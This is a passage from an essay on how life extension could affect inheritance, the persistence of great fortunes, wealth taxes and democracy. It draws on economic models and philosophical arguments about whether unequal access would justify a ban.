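Now suppose the owner dies. A 40% estate tax and an even split between two children leave each child with 30% of the money. If this happens every 30 years, the fortune grows 1.81-fold between deaths, so each heir gets 0.3 × 1.81 = 0.54 times what the parent started with.

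| Years | One owner who never dies | Whole family, with a death every 30 years | Each heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 52 | 2.4 | 0.04 |

The family as a whole still gains slightly on the economy, but after 200 years 64 people share the money.

Longer lives would not necessarily stop inheritance from breaking up fortunes. If everyone lived to 160 and had children at 30, parents and children would still die 30 years apart, so heirs' shares would shrink as fast as they do now. During the transition, though, an 80-year-old owner who gained another 80 years would see his fortune grow almost fivefold before he died. Each of his children would then start with about 1.5 times what he had when the treatment arrived, and each grandchild with about 0.8 times. If people put off having children until their sixties, each heir would receive at least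 as much as the parent had. In scenario C the fortune would hardly ever break up.

Heirs also tend to manage businesses worse than founders did. In 2007 the economist Morten Bennedsen and colleagues studied successions at Danish firms. They compared chief executives whose first child was a boy, who were more likely to hand the firm to a relative, with those whose first child was a girl. A child's sex should not otherwise affect profits, so the comparison let them estimate the effect of family succession, which cut the return on the firm's assets by at least four percentage points. Heirs also spend what they inherit. When 120 Vanderbilt heirs held a reunion in 1973, none of them was a millionaire, although Cornelius Vanderbilt had been the richest man in the world less than a century earlier.

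Inheritance can also make wealth more equal among the people who receive it, because even a modest bequest can multiply the wealth of someone who owned little. Among Danes whose parents had died, the share of wealth held by the richest 1% fell by more than five percentage points, from about 30%, compared with a similar group (World Economic Forum, 2016). Life extension would delay those bequests by decades.

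### How long do the very rich stay rich?

The ranking of great fortunes already changes faster than the table suggests. In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015) followed the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, published since 1982. Only 34 of the original names were still on it in 2014, and only 69 of the original families were, counting relatives. Arnott and colleagues conclude that heirs' wealth typically halves, relative to the country's income per person, every 20 years or less.

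These counts exaggerate how easily the rich become poor. The original members were 62 on average, so most would have died by 2014 however well their businesses did. The fortune needed to join the list also rose eightfold after inflation, so someone could grow much richer and still drop off.

About 10% of the list's members drop off each year and are replaced by the newly rich (Zheng, 2021), while only about 2% die (*Who is in equilibrium?*, 2024). So at least four fifths of the turnover on the list would continue if nobody died. But most of the people who drop off are near the bottom. According to Arnott and colleagues, newcomers replace only about 3% of the list's total wealth each year.

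Gomez (2016), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, revised in 2019, measured how fast the fortunes on the list grew. From 1983 to 2017 they grew 1.9 percentage points a year faster than the economy on average, almost exactly the rate in the example. Arnott and colleagues warn that these decades included the largest rise in share and bond prices in American history, so returns may be lower over the next century.

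Individual fortunes also swing by about 27% a year, and swings are costly. A fortune that rises by 27% and then falls by 27% ends up 7% smaller, because 1.27 × 0.73 is 0.93. On Gomez's model, the typical fortune therefore grows more slowly than the average one by half the square of the swing:

1.9% − 0.27²/2 = 1.9% − 3.6% = −1.7% a year.

If these rates held for a century, the average fortune would grow about sevenfold relative to the economy, but the typical one would shrink by more than four fifths by the same measure. Only about a quarter of owners would be further ahead than when they started, and a few enormous fortunes would account for the high average. The first rich people to stop ageing might therefore stay ahead as a group while most of them fell behind, unless they spread their money over many investments to reduce swings in its value.

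Death slows the concentration of wealth only modestly at present. Gomez (2023), in the *Supplement to "Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares"*, found that the richest Americans' share of national wealth grew by 3.1% a year between 2010 and 2017. Deaths took 0.9 points a year off that growth, and heirs who joined the group added back 0.3. Without either effect, the share would have grown by about 3.7% a year. The difference would be hard to notice within a decade, but after a century it would make the share about 1.8 times as large as it would otherwise have been.

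Some evidence suggests that it is becoming harder to join the richest Americans. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, treated each family as a single dynasty, so that Steve Jobs's widow, for example, kept his place on the list. The correlation between a dynasty's rank and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, and fewer new families entered the top 50 and the top 100. According to Graphic Online's *Meet the Forbes 400 Richest Americans of 2025*, that year's list had only 14 newcomers, and it took $3.8 billion to join.

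People also seem to change wealth rank less as they get older. Van Langenhove (2026) tracked Americans' wealth between the ages of 30 and 74 and found that only 29% moved meaningfully up or down relative to people born at the same time, mostly before 40. In a society of 150-year-olds, most people might therefore keep the same rank for many more decades, but nobody knows whether they would if they had another century to start businesses, lose money and retrain.

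The historical evidence on whether the rich stay ahead is mixed. In *The Gilded Age and Beyond*, Kalsi and Ward (2025) linked US census records from 1850 to 1940 and found that 72% of people in the richest 1% had left it ten years later. They estimated wealth from property values and live-in servants, and errors in those estimates probably inflate the figure. Among the grandchildren of men in the top 1%, 7% were in it themselves, which is seven times the share expected by chance. In Italy, surnames still give some indication of a family's wealth after six centuries.

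Trusts and foundations already hold money for longer than any person can. The Rockefeller Foundation, created in 1913, has outlived its founder, who died in 1937, and South Dakota has let private trusts last forever since 1983. But American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets a year, so their returns have to exceed that for them to keep pace with the economy. Founders and their families can also lose control. Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, complaining that it had little appreciation of the capitalism that paid for it. A founder who didn't age could hold money for as long as a foundation does and keep control of it.

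One in five American billionaires is already in their 80s or 90s (Coacci, 2025, *America's billionaires are older than ever*), so rejuvenation would postpone many inheritances at almost the same time. The access gap would matter less for wealth than this delay. A fortune that grew two percentage points a year faster than the economy for twenty extra years would become only about 1.5 times as large relative to the economy.

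### Three models with different answers

Bogojević, Balaž and Karapandža (2008), in *Consequences of increased longevity on wealth, fertility, and population growth*, modelled a society where people can buy another working life whenever they can afford one. Their method comes from physics, and they simplify a great deal:

- People marry someone with the same wealth, and every couple's money grows by the same factor during a working life.
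- Couples have as many children as they can while giving each one at least as good a financial start as they had.
- Anyone who can pay for life extension buys it, whatever else they have to give up.

In one example, money grows by half in each working life, raising a child costs 1 unit, and the treatment costs 3. Someone who starts with m units, has no children and buys the treatment begins the next life with 1.5m − 3 units.

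| Starting wealth | After one treatment | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | Cannot pay |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 10.5 | 12.75 |

People with less than six units of money may buy an extra life or two, but they run out and die. People with more than six live forever and keep getting richer, and no one moves from one group to the other.

Treatment also replaces children in this model. Without it, a couple with 8 units each would have one child, who would start with 15. With it, they have none, because having a child would leave each family member with less than 8. More generally, people who don't age can have children only if money grows by more than half in each working life. The population usually settles at a stable size even though some people never die.

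The descendants of people who could not afford the treatment can sometimes become rich enough to buy it, but only if wealth grows by a factor of at least about 1.62 per generation, or roughly 1.6% a year. In one simulation, the seller's most profitable price also made this possible in the United States, Britain and several other countries. Bogojević and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that commercial interests might ease the division between those who can afford treatment and those who cannot.

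However, the division depends heavily on the price, which never falls in the model. Halving the price would lower the dividing line from 6 units to 3. The model also has no taxes or public health systems. It shows what could happen if a treatment stayed expensive and families had to pay for it themselves, but not how likely that is.

Stevenson (2021), in *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Simple Artificial Societies*, reached an apparently opposite result. He simulated identical creatures on a grid of 2,500 food-growing cells. Each creature moves to the richest cell it can see, eats 3 units per turn, stores any surplus and sometimes reproduces. Once such a society had stabilized, lower death rates were associated with less inequality and more total wealth.

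The simulation does not show that longer lives make people more equal. Its creatures die only when their food runs out, so death is a result of poverty. Populations that reproduced slowly were less crowded, and fewer of their members starved. The creatures also earn no interest and leave nothing to their children.

Another of Stevenson's results is more relevant to people who get treatment first. The earliest creatures found an almost empty grid and built up large stores before it filled. In one scenario their advantage lasted more than 35,000 turns, and the society could not stabilize until they had used up their stores and died. Stevenson compares them to people who make fortunes at the start of technological revolutions.

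A formula in Jones (2014), in *Pareto and Piketty*, helps to explain the disagreement. In his simplest model, people spend a fixed share of their wealth, the rest earns a return, and everyone faces the same risk of death. When people die, their wealth goes in equal parts to everyone newly born. Inequality at the top is then

η = (r − g − τ − α) / (n + d)

where r is the return on wealth, g the growth of average wealth, τ a yearly wealth tax, α the share people spend, n population growth and d the death rate. The richest 1% own a share of 100^(η − 1). A share of 35%, about that of the United States, means that η is 0.77.

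Suppose that each year the population grows by 0.5% and 1.5% of people die. If the death rate fell to 1.2% and nothing else changed, η would rise to 0.91 and the top 1% would own about 65% of all wealth. At a death rate of 1%, they would own everything. An ageless population would have a death rate of 0.1%, far below the range where the formula makes sense.

Jones warns against changing one number while holding the others fixed. In a fuller version of the model, returns adjust to what people save, and the formula for inequality becomes η = n / (n + d). Lower death rates still increase inequality in a growing population. If the population is constant, however, there is no inequality, because each newborn inherits exactly the average amount.

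| Model | Does wealth earn more wealth? | What happens to it at death | Effect of fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogojević and colleagues | Yes | Children inherit it | Society splits in two |
| Jones, simple version | Yes | All newborns share it equally | Much more inequality |
| Jones, fuller version | Yes, but returns adjust | All newborns share it equally | More inequality, unless the population is constant |
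| Stevenson | No | It disappears | Less inequality, because fewer people are starving |

Real fortunes earn returns, and rich people rarely die because they have run out of money, so the first two models describe the top of society better than Stevenson's does. But both versions of Jones's model greatly overstate how much death reduces inequality, because real heirs are not a random sample of newborns. Life extension would probably increase inequality, but we can't tell from these models by how much.

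### Could a wealth tax do the work of death?

If people stopped dying, governments would collect almost no estate tax, but they could tax living owners instead. Taking 40% of a fortune every 30 years equals taking about 1.7% every year. A yearly tax of about 2% would keep the fortune in the first example growing at the same pace as the economy. Shrinking it as fast as each heir's share shrinks now would require a yearly tax of about 3.9%.

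Tax law already deals with owners that never die. Britain charges many trusts up to 6% of their value every ten years, because they would otherwise escape inheritance tax. Every 21 years, Canada taxes many trusts on their gains as if they had sold their assets. A government could tax ageless people in a similar way, for example by charging estate tax on very large fortunes once every 30 years. This would be easier than a yearly wealth tax because officials would need to value private companies less often.

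Rich people can leave a country that taxes wealth. Norway does, and many of its richest residents have moved to Switzerland. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) models such moves as a behavior that can spread from one rich person to another until it reaches a tipping point. Someone who expected to live for centuries would have more reason to move, because the tax savings would last longer.

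A wealth tax might also raise less money as turnover slowed. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (2022) finds more movement in and out of the top than most models assume, which keeps bringing new fortunes into the tax. If the same people stayed at the top, the government would keep taxing the same fortunes. In Jones's fuller model, a wealth tax does not reduce inequality, because returns before tax rise to offset it. That result depends on special assumptions about how people save, and he presents it as a warning rather than a forecast.

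Politics may be the greatest difficulty, because taxes, unlike death, can be repealed. Twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxed net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017. Wealthy people who did not age would have centuries to lobby for repeal, and a single success would let their wealth grow untaxed for a long time.

### Would unequal lifespans weaken democracy?

In a 2025 article, Blake argues that even if taxes kept fortunes in check, rich people who lived twice as long as poor people might stop seeing them as equals. He begins with the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that a stable democracy needs "civic friendship", the willingness to listen to fellow citizens and give their interests weight. People with this virtue sometimes accept less than they could get. Rawls thought they learn it by voting and arguing together.

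Blake adds that people find it easier to care about others whose lives resemble their own. Rich and poor are both born helpless, fall in love, choose work, and reach 30 and 50 with similar mixed feelings. They are, in a phrase he quotes from Charles Dickens, "fellow-passengers to the grave". If the rich could expect to live 160 years and the poor 80, turning 50 would mean something different to each, and the rich would choose careers and partners knowing they had time to start again. These differences might lead the rich to see the poor as another sort of creature.

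The philosophical claim that democracy needs fellow feeling, and that a shared life story supports it, seems plausible. But a shared lifespan is only one possible source of that feeling. Most people do not think less of a friend who has an illness that will kill her at 40, and religion, language, military service and neighbourhood can all make strangers feel like equals.

Blake's evidence is indirect because none of it measures the effect of unequal lifespans. He cites psychological research on rich people who explain poverty by poor people's moral failings or by something close to biological difference. He also points to colonial powers that called conquered peoples inferior races, and to early worries that families who could pay would use growth hormone to have taller children. These examples show that powerful people often exaggerate physical differences.

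Existing gaps in lifespan are a weak test of how a much larger one would affect trust between classes. Rich Americans already live many years longer than poor ones, but few people could say how many. Researchers could compare trust in places with larger and smaller gaps, though the effect of lifespan would be hard to separate from those of income, race and segregation. An 80-year gap that people could see in each other's faces would also differ from one that appears only in statistics.

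Blake's argument depends heavily on how long the access gap lasts. If everyone got the treatment within 20 years, most people would still expect similar lives, although those who died waiting would not get them. His concern is strongest if the gap lasts a generation or more, so that children grow up thinking it is normal. He does not conclude that society should reject life extension, and says there may be good enough reasons to accept unequal access.

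### Does inequality justify a ban or a delay?

The usual reply to people who would ban an unequal benefit is the levelling-down objection, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because it would make everyone equal, even though it would help nobody. Banning life extension because the poor could not get it looks similar, since a ban would take years from the rich without giving any to the poor.

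Some egalitarians accept that levelling down makes things better in one way but think it is still wrong overall. Others value helping the worst off rather than equality itself. On either view, a ban needs further justification.

The philosopher John Harris made the same point with a medical example. Hospitals give kidney transplants to some patients even though there are not enough kidneys for everyone, and few people think they should stop until there are. Harris thought life extension might create "parallel populations" of mortals and immortals, but he did not consider this a reason to deny it to people who could have it.

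Davis, whose Forced Choice policy would limit births among people who took the treatment, compared a ban on the treatment to suttee in a 2004 paper. Suttee was an Indian custom in which a widow burned to death on her husband's funeral pyre, and he argued that requiring everyone to die on time because some people must would be a collective version of it. He accepts that an early death may feel worse to people who see others escaping it, but he thinks this burden is much smaller than the decades of life that a ban would take from others.

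To put numbers on Davis's comparison, suppose one person in 100 could get 80 more years of life. Divided among the other 99, those years come to about ten months each. If we count everyone's losses equally, a ban would be justified only if the early users' advantage took more than ten months of life, or something equally valuable, from each of the others. If ten people in 100 could get the treatment, the threshold would be almost nine years, so the case for a ban weakens as access spreads.

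Giving up ten months could still be justified, however, because the levelling-down objection may fail here. It assumes that benefiting some people leaves everyone else as well off as before. One person's extra decades in a senior job, on a court or in control of a company can take opportunities from others, even though extra years of health alone do not. American law schools hired fewer young professors when older ones stayed on. Early users could also become landlords to people who were still waiting, or pay politicians to keep the treatment scarce. The people left behind would then be objecting to what others had done to them, rather than to inequality itself.

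That complaint is usually a better reason to limit the power than to withhold the treatment. Term limits would free up the jobs and wealth taxes would limit the fortunes, while the early users kept their health. Supporters of a ban could answer that the rich would block such laws, but a government too weak to tax its richest citizens would probably also be too weak to stop them from getting an injection abroad. The dictators whose long lives would do the most harm would also be among the people most able to ignore a ban.

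Holding treatment back until everyone could get it is less extreme than a permanent ban, but many people would die waiting. In the last section's example, half the world waited ten years for rejuvenation. Making the other half wait too would roughly double the 150 million deaths and save none of the people already waiting. The delay might even lengthen their wait, because early buyers help to pay for factories, and doctors learn from treating them.

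The case for delaying a treatment because of inequality alone would be strongest if only a few thousand people could ever afford it, it greatly increased their power, and governments could still keep it off the market. I think these conditions would rarely occur together. Delay to prevent permanent tyranny is a separate question, because that harm could last far longer than one generation.

A middle position is to fund access along with research. When governments fund the early science, before anyone knows how valuable the treatment will be, they could require companies to license it cheaply to poorer countries. If they waited for a finished product, its owner would have much more bargaining power. Governments could also decide which publicly funded patients are treated first, for instance by starting with those closest to death.

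Promises of future funding are easy to break, as the recent fall in international HIV funding shows. A levy on sales would be more reliable. If the levy equalled the price and the treatment cost the same everywhere, every course sold would pay for a free one. Rich patients would need repeated rounds of rejuvenation, so the levy would keep raising money for as long as they wanted to stay young.
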